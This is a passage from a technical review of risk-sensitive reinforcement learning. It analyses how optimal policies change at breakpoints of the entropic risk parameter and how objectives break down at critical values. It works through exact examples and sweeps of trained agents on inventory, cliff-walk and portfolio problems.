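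Marthe and colleagues use this property in an algorithm called DOLFIN (Distributional Optimality Front Iteration). It starts at the last step and finds the values of β at which the best action changes in each state. It then goes back one step and repeats the search separately on each interval between those values, because the return that follows an action depends on the policy used in later steps. The breakpoints of the whole problem are the union of those found in individual states.

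The search within a state avoids checking a fine grid by means of a guarantee. For a single choice, let ΔU be the gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions at the current β, and let ΔR be the distance between the lowest and highest possible returns. Marthe and colleagues prove that the best action stays best

- from 0 up to 8ΔU/ΔR², if the current β is 0;
- from β(1 − ΔU/ΔR) to β(1 + ΔU/ΔR), if the current β is positive.

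Both bounds use a limit on how fast an entropic score can change with β. For β = 0, the limit comes from Hoeffding's lemma, which implies that the score of a return with range ΔR is at most βΔR²/8 below the return's mean. The second-best action's score cannot rise as β grows, so the best action stays ahead at least until βΔR²/8 reaches the gap between the two actions' mean returns.

In the safe/risky example with p = 0.1, the gap at β = 0 is 3 and the range is 30, so the guarantee is 8 × 3/900 ≈ 0.027, a little over half of the true breakpoint of 0.050. With p = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.051, less than a third of the true breakpoint of 0.174. The guarantee is even weaker away from zero. At β = 0.04 with p = 0.1, the risky action leads by only 0.78, so the guaranteed interval runs from about 0.039 to 0.041, although the action is best from 0 to 0.050.

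The algorithm calculates the guaranteed interval, jumps to its end and starts again. Near a breakpoint, the gap and the jumps shrink towards zero, so the algorithm switches to a fixed minimum step. It can therefore miss a policy that is optimal only on an interval shorter than that step. Marthe and colleagues argue that in practice one cannot know in advance how many breakpoints lie between two values of β. In their example, the algorithm still needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than an even grid of the same accuracy.

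For a whole policy, the guarantee has to hold in every state at every step, so the smallest gap between the best two actions anywhere in the problem determines the length of the guaranteed interval of β. A large MDP will usually have some state in which two actions are almost tied, which makes the interval tiny even if the agent hardly ever visits that state and the choice there barely matters. The interval is useful for computing the front, but it's a bad measure of how robust a policy's behaviour is to the choice of β.

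### When one changed action matters

Marthe and colleagues also prove that if the rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP are drawn independently from continuous distributions, then with probability 1 each breakpoint changes only one action, in one state at one time step. Two actions could change together only if two unrelated equations had a solution at exactly the same β, which almost never happens with random numbers.

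The agent's behavior can change abruptly and completely when the policy changes in only one action. A policy specifies an action for every state, including states the agent never reaches. Suppose the agent starts at a fork between two corridors, each 50 steps long. If the action at the fork changes, only one entry in the policy changes, but the agent spends the next 50 steps in states it never visited before.

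At a breakpoint where the action changes in one state at one time, the mean return changes by the probability of reaching that state at that time, multiplied by the difference between the mean returns that follow the two actions. If the change is in the starting state, the probability is 1. In a state that one episode in a thousand reaches, a difference of 100 points between those returns changes the overall mean by only 0.1. So the number of breakpoints in a range of β is a poor measure of how sensitive the agent's behaviour is in that range.

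The theorem may also fail in problems that people design, because these often contain repetition. Suppose an agent makes the safe/risky choice with p = 0.1 in each of ten rounds, and the outcomes are independent. Entropic scores of independent rewards add up, so each round has the same breakpoint as a single choice. As β passes 0.050, the agent changes its action in all ten rounds at once, and the mean return falls from 70 to 40. A warehouse with several identical machines or a grid with symmetric routes can produce the same kind of change.

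### What happens near zero

Bäuerle and colleagues show that when one policy is the unique best at β = 0, it stays optimal for sufficiently small β. A designer who sets β to a very small positive value to add a little caution may therefore get the same policy as with no risk aversion.

If several policies have the same mean, a small β breaks the tie. In another example from their 2024 paper, the reward is −1, 0 or 1, and three actions differ only in how often they give the two extremes. All three have a mean of zero, so they are equally good at β = 0. Under any risk aversion (β > 0), only the action with the least spread is optimal. A planner that maximises the mean and breaks ties arbitrarily could return one of the other two.

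Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) show in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* that, in discounted problems, a stationary policy is optimal for all sufficiently small β exactly when it has the highest mean return and wins any ties that follow. Ties in the mean are broken by the lowest average squared return, which is then the same as the lowest variance. Remaining ties are broken by the highest average cubed return, and so on with alternating signs. They suggest that this is a reason to solve a risk-averse problem even when the mean is the real objective, since a tiny β selects the safest of the policies with the best mean.

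This only works if β is small enough, and the theorem does not give a threshold for a given problem. If the best and second-best means are very close, the risk-neutral policy may no longer be optimal even at a β that seems negligible.

### Discounting spreads a breakpoint over time

Under static entropic risk, discounting makes the agent less risk-averse as the episode goes on, as in the repeated gambles from 1976. An agent with risk parameter β and discount factor δ acts after t steps as if its risk parameter were β × δ^t.

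Bäuerle and colleagues (2026) prove that for every discount factor δ there is an interval of β starting at zero on which one stationary policy is optimal. However large β is at the start, β × δ^t eventually falls into that interval. From then on the agent follows one fixed rule, so an optimal policy may vary only for finitely many initial steps. The result holds for finite state spaces and can fail for infinite ones. An earlier paper had already stated it, but Bäuerle and colleagues found an error in that paper's proof and wrote a new one.

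The main numerical example is a series of lotteries for a prize of 7. Every second step, the agent can pay 1 for an 80% chance of the prize, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 along with a 20% chance. The prize arrives one step later, so with δ = 0.95 it is worth 6.65. Paying 1 is best on average, at 4.32 per lottery against 2.33 for receiving 1, but it can lead to a loss of 1, while receiving 1 guarantees a gain of at least 1.

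At β = 1, the best policy takes the money in the first four lotteries and pays in all later ones. It scores about 22.8, compared with 21.4 for paying every time and 15.6 for taking the money every time.

The agent switches when the effective risk parameter falls below the breakpoint for a single lottery, β ≈ 0.67. Two steps pass between lotteries, so the effective parameter is multiplied by 0.95² = 0.9025 each time. With β = 1, it is 0.74 at the fourth lottery and 0.66 at the fifth, where the agent switches. The policy as a whole therefore changes at β values of 0.67, 0.74, 0.83, 0.91, 1.01 and so on, each about 11% higher than the last. At each of these values, the agent takes the money in one more lottery. Doubling β from 1 to 2 raises the number of lotteries in which it takes the money from 4 to 11.

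Discounting replaces one large jump with many smaller ones, because the lotteries no longer all switch at the same β as they did in the ten-round example above. Raising β now makes the agent stay cautious for longer. The first switch lowers the mean discounted return by about 2, and each later switch lowers it by about 10% less than the one before.

One drawback is that the agent becomes less cautious over time. At β = 1, it takes the money at first but starts paying at the fifth lottery, which is identical to the first. If the risk of losing matters as much in the tenth lottery as in the first, static entropic risk with discounting is the wrong objective for every value of β.

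People often solve a discounted problem in place of a long-run average one, and the way the discounted policy changes over time matters here too. In the lottery example at β = 1, the policy with the best long-run average takes the money every time. The discounted policy does the same in the early lotteries but later switches to paying. As δ approaches 1, this switch comes later and later but never disappears. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that, when the system mixes well, the discounted policy's rule for the first step is optimal for the long-run average once δ is close enough to 1. An engineer who trains an agent with discounting and wants the long-run policy should therefore use the rule for the first step, not the one the agent finally settles on.

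With a prize of 3.5 instead of 7, the policy with the best discounted mean changes at a discount factor of δ ≈ 0.9525. Near that value, the length of the initial phase no longer rises or falls steadily with δ, so a sweep over β may look quite different at two slightly different discount factors.

### A stability boundary that jumps

Bäuerle and colleagues also study how the length of the stable interval near zero depends on the discount factor δ. A small change in δ usually moves the interval's boundary only slightly, but they construct an example in which the boundary moves more than slightly.

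An agent chooses once between two options, A and B. Option A pays 0.25 immediately. In the next period it costs 1 and adds a gamble that pays −1 or 1 with equal probability, and one period later it pays 1. Option B gives only a gamble in the next period, which pays −1.8 with probability 10% and 0.2 otherwise. Both gambles have a mean of zero. The certain payments of option A add up to

0.25 − δ + δ² = (δ − 0.5)².

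Option A therefore has the higher mean at every discount factor except 0.5, where the means are equal. Option B has the lower variance, 0.36 against 1. When δ is close to 0.5, A's advantage in the mean is so small that B becomes optimal at a tiny β, approximately 12.5 × (δ − 0.5)². At δ = 0.51 this is 0.00125. At δ = 0.5, B is already optimal at β = 0 and remains so until β ≈ 3.49, when its worse worst case makes it no longer optimal. Moving δ from 0.51 to 0.5 thus lengthens the stable interval from about 0.00125 to about 3.49.

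At β = 1 the agent chooses B at both discount factors, but the range of β over which the policy with the best mean remains optimal changes abruptly between them. Someone who calculates that the risk-neutral policy is stable up to β = 3.49 at one discount factor therefore can't assume a similar limit at the next one. Bäuerle and colleagues show that the stable interval can be much longer at a single discount factor than at its neighbours, but not much shorter.

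### Breakdown at a critical value of β

So far every policy has had a finite score at every β. Bounded returns guarantee this, and returns are bounded in problems with a fixed number of steps or with discounting. If a task can go on indefinitely and costs add up without discounting, the entropic score may be infinite.

A task that costs 1 per step and ends with probability 0.1 at each step takes ten steps on average. Its entropic cost, the score with the sign reversed, is (1/β) ln E[exp(βN)], where N is the number of steps. The chance that the task lasts beyond n steps is 0.9^n, while the weight of such an episode grows like exp(βn). If 0.9 × exp(β) is below 1, the product of the two shrinks as n grows and the expectation is finite. The expectation becomes infinite when β reaches −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1054.

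| β | Entropic cost of the task |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.4 |
| 0.09 | 21.9 |
| 0.100 | 30.3 |
| 0.105 | 54.6 |
| 0.1053 | 71.4 |
| 0.1054 and above | infinite |

Suppose the agent can avoid the task by accepting a fixed cost of 50. At β = 0.100 it prefers the task by a wide margin. At β ≈ 0.1048, less than 5% higher, it switches to the fixed cost, and its average cost rises from 10 to 50. Above the critical value it would accept any finite cost to avoid the task, even a million. If every available policy has an infinite cost, the objective no longer distinguishes between them.

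An error in the model can have the same effect as a change in β. If the true chance of ending is 0.095 per step instead of 0.1, the average length of the task rises only from 10 to about 10.5 steps, but the critical value of β falls to 0.0998. A designer who chose β = 0.100 would then calculate an entropic cost of 30 when the correct value is infinite.

Many simulators end every episode after a maximum number of steps, which keeps the entropic cost finite but does not solve the problem. At β = 0.12, the cost is about 140 with a limit of 1,000 steps and about 1,240 with a limit of 10,000, even though hardly any episodes reach either limit. The cost then depends mainly on the step limit, which nobody chose with risk in mind. At β = 0.100, however, a limit of 1,000 steps changes the cost by less than 0.1.

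Control engineers have long known this effect from problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. In *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (2016, first published in 1981), Whittle replaced the expected cost with an exponential criterion and showed that the optimal control is still linear. He called the point at which the criterion fails "neurotic breakdown". *Risk Sensitive Utility*, a set of lecture notes, describes a decision maker so pessimistic that fear of the unknown overrides the known statistics.

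A one-step case shows how it comes about. A controller observes a deviation x and applies a correction u, after which random noise w with variance 1 is added. The cost is half of u² plus half of (x + u + w)². With entropic parameter β, the best correction is

u = −x/(2 − β), for β below 1.

The controller removes 50% of the deviation at β = 0, 67% at β = 0.5 and 91% at β = 0.9. There are no breakpoints, because the controller can adjust its correction by any amount. At β = 1, however, the cost becomes infinite for every correction. The probability of large noise falls like exp(−w²/2) while its weight in the score grows like exp(βw²/2), so the two cancel at β = 1.

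*On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* gives the general condition, which compares 1/(β × noise variance) with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the costs and the dynamics.

This 2019 paper shows that dynamic programming gives an exact solution when the first quantity is larger, and that the objective is undefined when that quantity is smaller. Doubling the noise variance therefore halves the critical β. According to the Stanford lecture slides *Linear exponential quadratic regulator*, the cost beyond that point is infinite under every policy.

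In simulations in *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021), a controller with an exponential cost regulates the state more strictly as its parameter rises above 0.006, but uses more control effort. *State-Output Risk-Constrained Quadratic Control of Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2022) simulates a system under voltage shocks. A similar controller does better there than risk-neutral control but breaks down at a parameter of 0.05, which rules out further improvement. The paper concludes that such a controller is not "set and forget". Showing this weakness helps both papers' case for a rival method, but the breakdown itself is a mathematical fact.

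The same issue affects MDPs in which the agent maximises total reward without discounting. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* proves that a stationary policy is optimal for entropic risk in this setting if the MDP is transient, which roughly means that every policy eventually reaches an end. The paper suggests that total reward may be preferable to discounting in many risk-averse applications, since a stationary policy is easier to analyse, interpret and deploy. However, transience does not guarantee a finite score. The task that ends with probability 0.1 per step is transient, but its cost is infinite from β ≈ 0.1054. Without discounting, the agent's caution does not fade over time, but the designer has to check that β is below the critical value, which depends on how quickly the probability of long episodes falls with their length.

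## What exact calculations on small problems show

When a problem is small and its probabilities are all known, a computer can calculate the best policy at each risk level with little or no error. Any difference in behaviour between two levels then comes from the objective rather than from random variation in training.

### How the search jumps between breakpoints

A single choice is enough to show how DOLFIN, the algorithm of Marthe and colleagues from the previous section, moves from one breakpoint to the next. Suppose an agent must pick one of two ways to lose money: a fair coin flip that costs 0 or 1, or a gamble that costs 2 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. (Marthe and colleagues use the same numbers as gains for a risk-seeking agent, which gives the same breakpoint.) The gamble has the better mean, −0.02 against −0.5, but the worse worst case. The two options tie when exp(β)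 = 49, at β ≈ 3.89. The search does not know this and proceeds as follows:

1. At β = 0, the means differ by 0.48 and the returns span a range of 2. The guarantee from the previous section says that the gamble stays best up to 8 × 0.48/2² = 0.96, so the search jumps there.
2. At β = 0.96, the scores differ by 0.557. The gamble is now safe up to 0.96 × (1 + 0.557/2) ≈ 1.23, which is the next stop.
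3. Further jumps lead to about 1.57, 2.01, 2.51, 3.00, 3.37, 3.60 and 3.73.
4. When the guaranteed jump is shorter than a minimum step, here 0.01, the search moves by the minimum step until the coin flip scores higher. The breakpoint lies between the last two values.
5. Beyond the breakpoint the scores move apart again and the jumps get longer.

In the original version of this example, the search covered the range from 0 to 8 with 22 evaluations, whereas an even grid with the same accuracy needs 800.

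In a problem with several time steps, DOLFIN also stores the full distribution of returns for each interval of β. A single run therefore produces every policy on the optimality front, along with the information needed to calculate each policy's CVaR at any α or the probability that its return falls below any target.

### An inventory problem with twenty optimal policies

Marthe and colleagues applied the algorithm to a store that can hold ten units of one product and trades for ten periods, starting empty. Demand in each period is the number of heads in ten fair coin flips. A unit sells for 4, costs 2 to buy and costs 1 per period to store, and each order has a fixed cost of 3. Every optimal policy orders enough to bring the stock up to a target whenever it is at or below some threshold. The thresholds and targets vary with the period and with β.

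The search found 20 different optimal policies. In all the problems they tried, Marthe and colleagues saw only one action change at each breakpoint. A policy for this store has 110 entries, one for each of 11 stock levels in each of ten periods. If each policy is optimal over a single range of risk levels, there are 19 breakpoints, so the most cautious and the risk-neutral policies differ in at most 19 entries.

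The table compares the risk-neutral policy with the best of the 20 on each measure. The last column gives the best result of any policy, including those that track past profits.

| Measure | Risk-neutral policy | Best of the 20 | Best with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 31.45 | 32.54 | not reported |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 34.68 | 35.56 | not reported |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 44.74 | 45.03 | not reported |
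| Chance of earning at most 25% of the best mean | 0.0111% | 0.00126% | 0.00006% |
| Chance of earning at most 50% of the best mean | 0.573% | 0.326% | 0.079% |
| Chance of earning at most 75% of the best mean | 9.77% | 8.78% | 4.47% |

At α = 0.05, the best of the 20 policies improves CVaR by only 3.5%, and at α = 0.5 by 0.6%. But the chance of earning less than a quarter of the best mean falls about ninefold, from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 79,000. Such episodes make up only about 0.2% of the worst twentieth, so removing most of them barely changes its average.

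The choice of β hardly changes CVaR in this store. It matters more to an owner who goes bankrupt if profit falls below a quarter of its usual level, because it can cut the risk of bankruptcy ninefold. Even so, that reduction prevents only one bankruptcy in about 10,000 runs.

Marthe and colleagues chose the best policy separately for each measure, so the rows may describe different policies among the 20. They also do not report mean returns for these policies, so we do not know how much caution reduces average profit.

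Memory matters more here than the choice of β. For the lowest target, the best of the 20 policies has a ninth of the risk-neutral policy's risk, and allowing memory lowers the risk by another factor of 20. With memory, a policy can stop taking risks once the store has earned enough, as in the coin example of the first section. Planning with a nested version of the target is worse than ignoring risk. The resulting policy falls below the lowest target in 0.154% of episodes and below half of the best mean in every episode.

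### Four portfolios that differ much more

A problem with fewer switches can still be far more sensitive. In the investment problem of Xia and Glynn, where an investor splits $10,000 between a riskless and a risky asset, the policy with the best mean earns $311.65 a day on average and loses $45.17 on average in the worst 34% of days. The policy with the best CVaR at that level cuts this loss to $4.43, but its average profit is $37.55, which is 88% less than the best mean.

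Xia and Glynn also fixed the level at 0.25 and gave the mean some weight in the objective. The weight then plays the same role as a risk level, with a lower weight meaning more caution:

| Weight on the mean | Average loss in the worst 25% of days | Average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $14.24 | $37.55 |
| 0.22 | $24.20 | $94.64 |
| 0.4 | $51.84 | $190.42 |
| 2 | $128.52 | $311.65 |

If these were the only four policies, the breakpoints would be at weights of about 0.17, 0.29 and 0.63. Each breakpoint is the extra loss divided by the extra profit, for example (24.20 − 14.24)/(94.64 − 37.55) ≈ 0.17. As the weight passes 0.29, the average profit and the loss on bad days both double. There may be policies in between that would split this change into smaller ones.

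The store problem has 20 policies with nearly the same CVaR, while the portfolio problem has at least four with very different results. However, Xia and Glynn's figures are for single days, so they measure day-to-day risk rather than the investor's final outcome.

### A cliff that the agent stops crossing

Marthe and colleagues also solved a small grid world in which an agent has 15 steps to reach a goal beside a cliff. Falling gives −0.5. Reaching the goal at step h gives 1 − h/30, so a faster route earns more but runs closer to the edge. At each step there is a small chance that the agent moves in a random direction. (The paper puts this chance at 30% in the main text and 10% in the appendix that contains the results.)

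At β = −10, which is strongly risk-seeking, the agent walks along the edge. At β = 5 it takes the long way round. At β = 10, an agent in the top right corner pushes upwards, away from the cliff, and no longer tries to reach the goal. This makes sense under the objective because staying away earns 0, and a large β gives so much weight to the −0.5 for falling that even a small chance of it outweighs the reward at the goal. Raising β to make an agent more careful may therefore stop it from completing its task.

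Outcomes differ modestly over the rest of the range. The risk-neutral policy falls in 4.50% of episodes and the safest policy in 3.72%, the lowest rate any policy can achieve. The chance of not reaching the goal drops from 4.84% to 4.65% at best. CVaR at α = 0.05 rises from −0.43 to −0.37, and at α = 0.5 it is 0.58 with or without risk aversion. Memory does not help reduce the chance of falling or of not reaching the goal, because the agent collects a reward only at the end and has no earlier gains to protect.

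More caution can even make the tail worse. When Marthe and colleagues chose a policy using the entropic value at risk (EVaR) at α = 0.1, its CVaR at that level was −0.08, compared with 0.08 for the risk-neutral policy. EVaR's extra caution can lead to a policy that avoids some falls but earns too little in the rest of the worst tenth of episodes. Nested CVaR did worst, with its policy falling off the cliff in at least half of all episodes at every level from 0.05 to 0.5. This is probably because nesting assumes bad luck at every step, which makes a fall seem almost unavoidable whatever the agent does.

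### A second cliff, with only two levels

*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger cliff walk, with 4 rows and 12 columns. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of 30. The agent slips with probability 2% in the row next to the cliff, 80% in the middle row and never in the top row. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent learned from 500 episodes in each of ten runs, so the result is not exact, but the problem is small enough to show the pattern clearly.

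With the risk parameter θ set to 0.0001, the agent took the short route beside the cliff, as an ordinary risk-neutral learner did. With θ set to 10, it preferred routes farther from the cliff. Naskar and colleagues conclude that the policies become more risk-averse as θ increases.

The effect is in the right direction, but two risk levels that differ by a factor of 100,000 show little about how sensitive the policy is to the risk level. At θ = 0.0001, a 2% chance of losing 30 counts as a loss of 0.601, practically the same as its mean of 0.6. At θ = 10, it counts as a loss of 29.6, so the agent plans almost as if the slip were certain. The experiment compares plain averaging with near-worst-case planning, and the route could change at any level between the two, all at once or in several steps.

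### A 1% chance that reverses a choice

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example simple enough to find the breakpoint by hand. In the normal state, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of moving the agent to a bad state, where it receives −10 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bad state has a value of −100.

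A risk-neutral agent takes the risky action because it is worth 0.917, while playing safe once and then taking the risk is worth 0.826. An agent with θ = 0.1 takes the safe action because it is worth 0, while the risky action is worth −47.59.

This seems a dramatic effect for a moderate-looking parameter, but 0.1 is very large for this problem. Solving

exp(θ/0.9) = 0.99 + 0.01 × exp(100θ)

puts the breakpoint at θ ≈ 0.0021, almost 50 times lower. At θ = 0.1, the agent would refuse the risky action unless the chance of the bad state were below about 1 in 187,000. The risk-neutral preference is also fragile, because the risky action stops being worthwhile on average once that chance exceeds 1.1%. A little aversion is therefore enough to tip the balance, and the switch costs less than one point of mean return.

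### What these two papers optimise

Both papers use a recursion that Evan Porteus studied in 1975. It keeps θ the same at every step, so it is nested entropic risk. It is easier to learn from because one stationary policy is optimal for it, but it is a surrogate for the static objective.

In the two-action example, the nested agent at θ = 0.1 plays safe forever. The matching static parameter starts at 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111 and shrinks by 10% with every step. We can calculate the static agent's policy by working backwards from the point where this parameter is too small to matter. The agent plays safe for the first 38 steps and takes the risky action in every step after that, so it eventually ends up in the bad state. This looks acceptable from the starting point because discounting has reduced the loss to less than 2% of its original size.

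For an agent that always takes the risky action in the example, the recursion gives −53.6 and the static objective gives −51.5. This contradicts the claim by Thoppe and colleagues, in one version of their paper, that the recursion gives exactly the static exponential utility for stationary policies. Naskar and colleagues, who include several of the same people, report that the two objectives can also rank stationary policies differently. They cite an error bound, but it requires non-negative rewards, and the rewards in their own cliff walk are negative. The cliff experiment is therefore evidence about nested entropic risk, and it would be a mistake to read its θ as the β of a static objective.

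### Caution that still takes the risky corridor

The strangest behaviour comes from another objective that measures risk step by step. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty from the mean return. The penalty is a risk aversion coefficient multiplied by the sum of the variances of the individual rewards, each measured around the average reward at that step among the episodes still running. The idea comes from trading, where a bank cares about profits and losses in each period as well as the final total.

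They tested it on a grid from a 2012 paper by Moldovan and Abbeel. The goal pays 35, obstacles cost 35, and every other step costs 1. An episode lasts at most 35 steps, and in 8% of steps the agent takes a random action. The shortest path to the goal runs through a narrow corridor between obstacles. For fixed target rewards the computer can solve the problem exactly, and an outer search then looks for the best targets. These are the paths when noise does not interfere:

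| Risk aversion | What the agent does | Reaches the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Takes the corridor and enters the goal on the fourth step | Yes |
| Intermediate | Takes the same corridor, makes waiting moves next to the goal and enters on the sixth step | Yes |
| High | Heads straight into an obstacle and accepts the −35 | No |

The moderately cautious agent still uses the corridor. It runs the same risk of hitting an obstacle on the way and gives up 2 points to arrive later. Waiting makes the time of the reward more predictable, which lowers the variance that the objective penalizes. All four intended moves succeed in only about 75% of episodes. If the fourth reward is 35 in those episodes and −1 in the others, its variance is 0.75 × 0.25 × 36² = 243. If the agent could collect the 35 on the sixth step in 95% of episodes, the variance there would be only 62.

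The agent's choice at high aversion is easier to defend. Staying clear of the obstacles for all 35 steps would lose about 35 points, and a random move could still make the loss larger. Hitting an obstacle at once gives the same loss with less uncertainty. Cacciamani and colleagues consider this more coherent than a long detour to the goal. That is a fair reading of the objective, but few people who ask for a cautious robot would want one that drives into the nearest obstacle.

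Two repairs to the objective help only partly. The first stops applying the full penalty to unexpectedly high rewards. The agent then takes a longer, safer route to the goal at some fairly high levels of aversion, but it still makes two pointless vertical moves at some levels and a pointless round trip at others. The second scores each reward with an exponential utility. This removes the round trips, but the unnecessary upward steps remain at one level. So even within this family of objectives, raising the coefficient does not steadily shift the agent from fast routes to careful ones.

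When Cacciamani and colleagues trained a neural network on the same kind of objective, the odd waiting moves did not appear, because the gain from them is too small for the training method to find. They suggest that this may be an advantage in practice, since imprecise training keeps the worst features of the objective from showing up in the agent's behaviour. But a trained agent can then look sensible even if its objective is not, and a better optimiser could bring the waiting moves back.

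The same objective changes the policy gradually when an agent must sell a million shares over five days. A risk-neutral trader sells equal amounts each day. As the coefficient rises, the trained agent sells more on the first days, until it sells everything at once. The steps are small because the agent can choose any amount, as with the controller in the previous section. Some of the abruptness in grid worlds therefore comes from allowing only eight moves.

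### How far the results extend to large problems

Small models are good for showing what behavior is optimal under an objective, such as giving up on the goal or waiting beside it. They are much less useful for estimating how often a designer's chosen risk level will be close to a breakpoint in a large problem.

Marthe and colleagues came closest to a survey by generating random problems, each a single choice between actions with random reward distributions on the range from 0 to 1. They counted the breakpoints for β from −15 to 15. With ten possible rewards, the average number rose only from 1.25 to 2.36 as the number of actions went from 5 to 50. With ten actions, it rose from 1.42 to 2.05 as the number of possible rewards went from 5 to 50. Their theoretical upper limit is much higher. For the ten-period store, it has more than 200 digits, while they found 20 policies.

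This suggests that a single choice usually has few breakpoints. A large problem, however, contains thousands of choices, and each can add more breakpoints. Most of these may affect only states that the agent rarely visits, or a few may redirect the whole episode. We cannot determine which is more common from random single choices. The other examples are not a representative sample either, because researchers pick small problems in which risk aversion visibly changes the behaviour. When a problem is too large to solve exactly, researchers usually train agents at several risk levels and compare what they do.

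## What sweeps over risk levels show in trained agents

A trained agent only approximates the best policy for its risk level, so differences between agents trained at different levels come partly from the objective and partly from how well each agent learned. In recent sweeps, some results could not have come from the objective, and in others the risk level could hardly have affected the result.

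### Six levels of caution in one portfolio

In *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, Moghimi and Ku (2026) trained investment agents at six risk levels. Each agent divides its money among a fund of US shares, a gold fund and cash that earns nothing, and can rebalance daily for 63 trading days (about three months). Trading costs 0.25% of the amount traded. The price data run from 2005 to 2024, and the last fifth is used for testing.

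The agents learned offline, which means that they could not try out trades of their own. They had only a fixed set of trades, recorded while another agent was learning to maximise its average return. Their objective was

ω × mean + (1 − ω) × CVaR at α = 0.2,

applied to the return of the whole episode. An agent with ω = 1 is risk-neutral, and lower values of ω mean more caution. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to the agent that supplied the data. The ± figures are standard deviations across training seeds, which are repeated runs with different random numbers.

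| ω | Mean, training period | CVaR, training period | Mean, test period | CVaR, test period | Largest fall from a peak, test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 93.9 ± 1.4 | 6.9 ± 3.1 | 99.2 ± 0.7 | 0.9 ± 1.7 | 24.2% |
| 0.8 | 92.5 ± 2.4 | 8.3 ± 3.2 | 97.7 ± 2.3 | 3.6 ± 5.4 | 23.9% |
| 0.6 | 91.6 ± 4.7 | 11.5 ± 8.5 | 96.3 ± 6.1 | 5.8 ± 8.9 | 23.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.7 ± 4.6 | 14.4 ± 15.1 | 94.3 ± 5.7 | 11.7 ± 15.5 | 21.2% |
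| 0.2 | 80.3 ± 5.4 | 28.6 ± 24.4 | 84.5 ± 8.8 | 30.7 ± 15.9 | 15.3% |
| 0.0 | 80.8 ± 11.3 | 22.7 ± 48.0 | 87.4 ± 16.5 | 33.2 ± 40.6 | 24.5% |

Mean return and CVaR change unevenly as ω falls. Lowering ω from 1.0 to 0.4 reduces mean return by about 5 points in both the training and test periods, and raises CVaR by 7 points in training and 11 in the test. The single step from 0.4 to 0.2 has a larger effect than that whole range, reducing mean return by 8 to 10 points and raising CVaR by 14 points in training and 19 in the test. Moghimi and Ku point out this jump and note that it appears in both periods, so it is not just a peculiarity of the training data.

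A breakpoint between 0.4 and 0.2 would produce this pattern, but six risk levels are too few to distinguish a sudden switch from a steep slope. Results also vary more between seeds as the agent becomes more cautious. If these figures come from five seeds, as in the paper's other experiments, the average CVaR at ω = 0 in the training period has a standard error of about 21 points, which is larger than its difference from the risk-neutral agent.

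The figures at ω = 0 are also hard to reconcile. In the test period, the CVaR varies greatly between seeds, but the largest fall from a peak has a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.2 percentage points and is back at the risk-neutral value. One would expect seeds that differ so much in their bad quarters to differ in their worst losses too.

### More aversion does not always improve the tail

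In the training period CVaR rises as ω falls to 0.2, and then drops from 28.6 to 22.7 at ω = 0, where CVaR is the entire objective. Exact optimisation could not produce this drop. To see why, write the objective as CVaR + ω × gap, where the gap is the mean minus the CVaR. Suppose policy A is best at some weight and policy B is best at a lower weight ω. Each scores at least as well as the other at its own weight, and adding these two inequalities shows that B's gap is no larger than A's. B also scores at least as well as A at the lower weight, so

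CVaR of B − CVaR of A ≥ ω × (gap of A − gap of B) ≥ 0.

Lowering ω can therefore never make the CVaR worse if the agent finds the best policy each time.

Training also rewarded the agents for imitating the recorded trades, which weakens the argument slightly. Adding the two inequalities cancels a fixed imitation term, so the gap still should not widen as ω falls, although the CVaR itself could drop. In the training period, however, the gap widened from 51.7 to 58.1. Moghimi and Ku attribute the better result at ω = 0.2 to more stable training than with pure CVaR, which fits the smaller spread between seeds.

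A sweep over α has no such guarantee, even with perfect training. In the earlier example of a policy that returns 1, 1, 1 or 10 and one that returns 0, 4, 4 or 4, the first is best at α = 0.25 and the second at α = 0.5. If an experimenter trains an agent at each of these levels and scores both by CVaR at α = 0.5, the more averse agent gets 1 and the less averse one gets 2. The more averse agent is optimal at its own level, but it was trained to improve the worst quarter of its returns and is scored here on the worst half.

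### Agents that lose on their own objective

The objective is a weighted sum of the two columns for each period, so we can calculate each agent's score at all the other weights. The next table shows these scores for the training period.

| Objective | Score of the agent trained for it | Best score of any agent | Agent with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 1.0 | 93.9 | 93.9 | ω = 1.0 |
| ω = 0.8 | 75.7 | 76.5 | ω = 1.0 |
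| ω = 0.6 | 59.5 | 59.6 | ω = 0.2 |
| ω = 0.4 | 44.1 | 49.3 | ω = 0.2 |
| ω = 0.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | ω = 0.2 |
| ω = 0.0 | 22.7 | 28.6 | ω = 0.2 |

Only two of the six agents outperform the others on the objective they were trained for. The differences are negligible at ω = 0.8 and 0.6, but at ω = 0.4 the agent trained at 0.2 scores 5 points higher than the one trained at 0.4. In the test period, only the agents trained at 1.0 and 0 ever have the best average score, and the switch between them comes at ω ≈ 0.73.

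The spread between seeds makes each of these comparisons uncertain, but the six agents do not form an optimality front like the one Marthe and colleagues computed for their store. A user who has trained several agents should evaluate all of them on the desired objective instead of assuming that the one trained at the matching risk level is best. This takes almost no extra work once the agents are trained.

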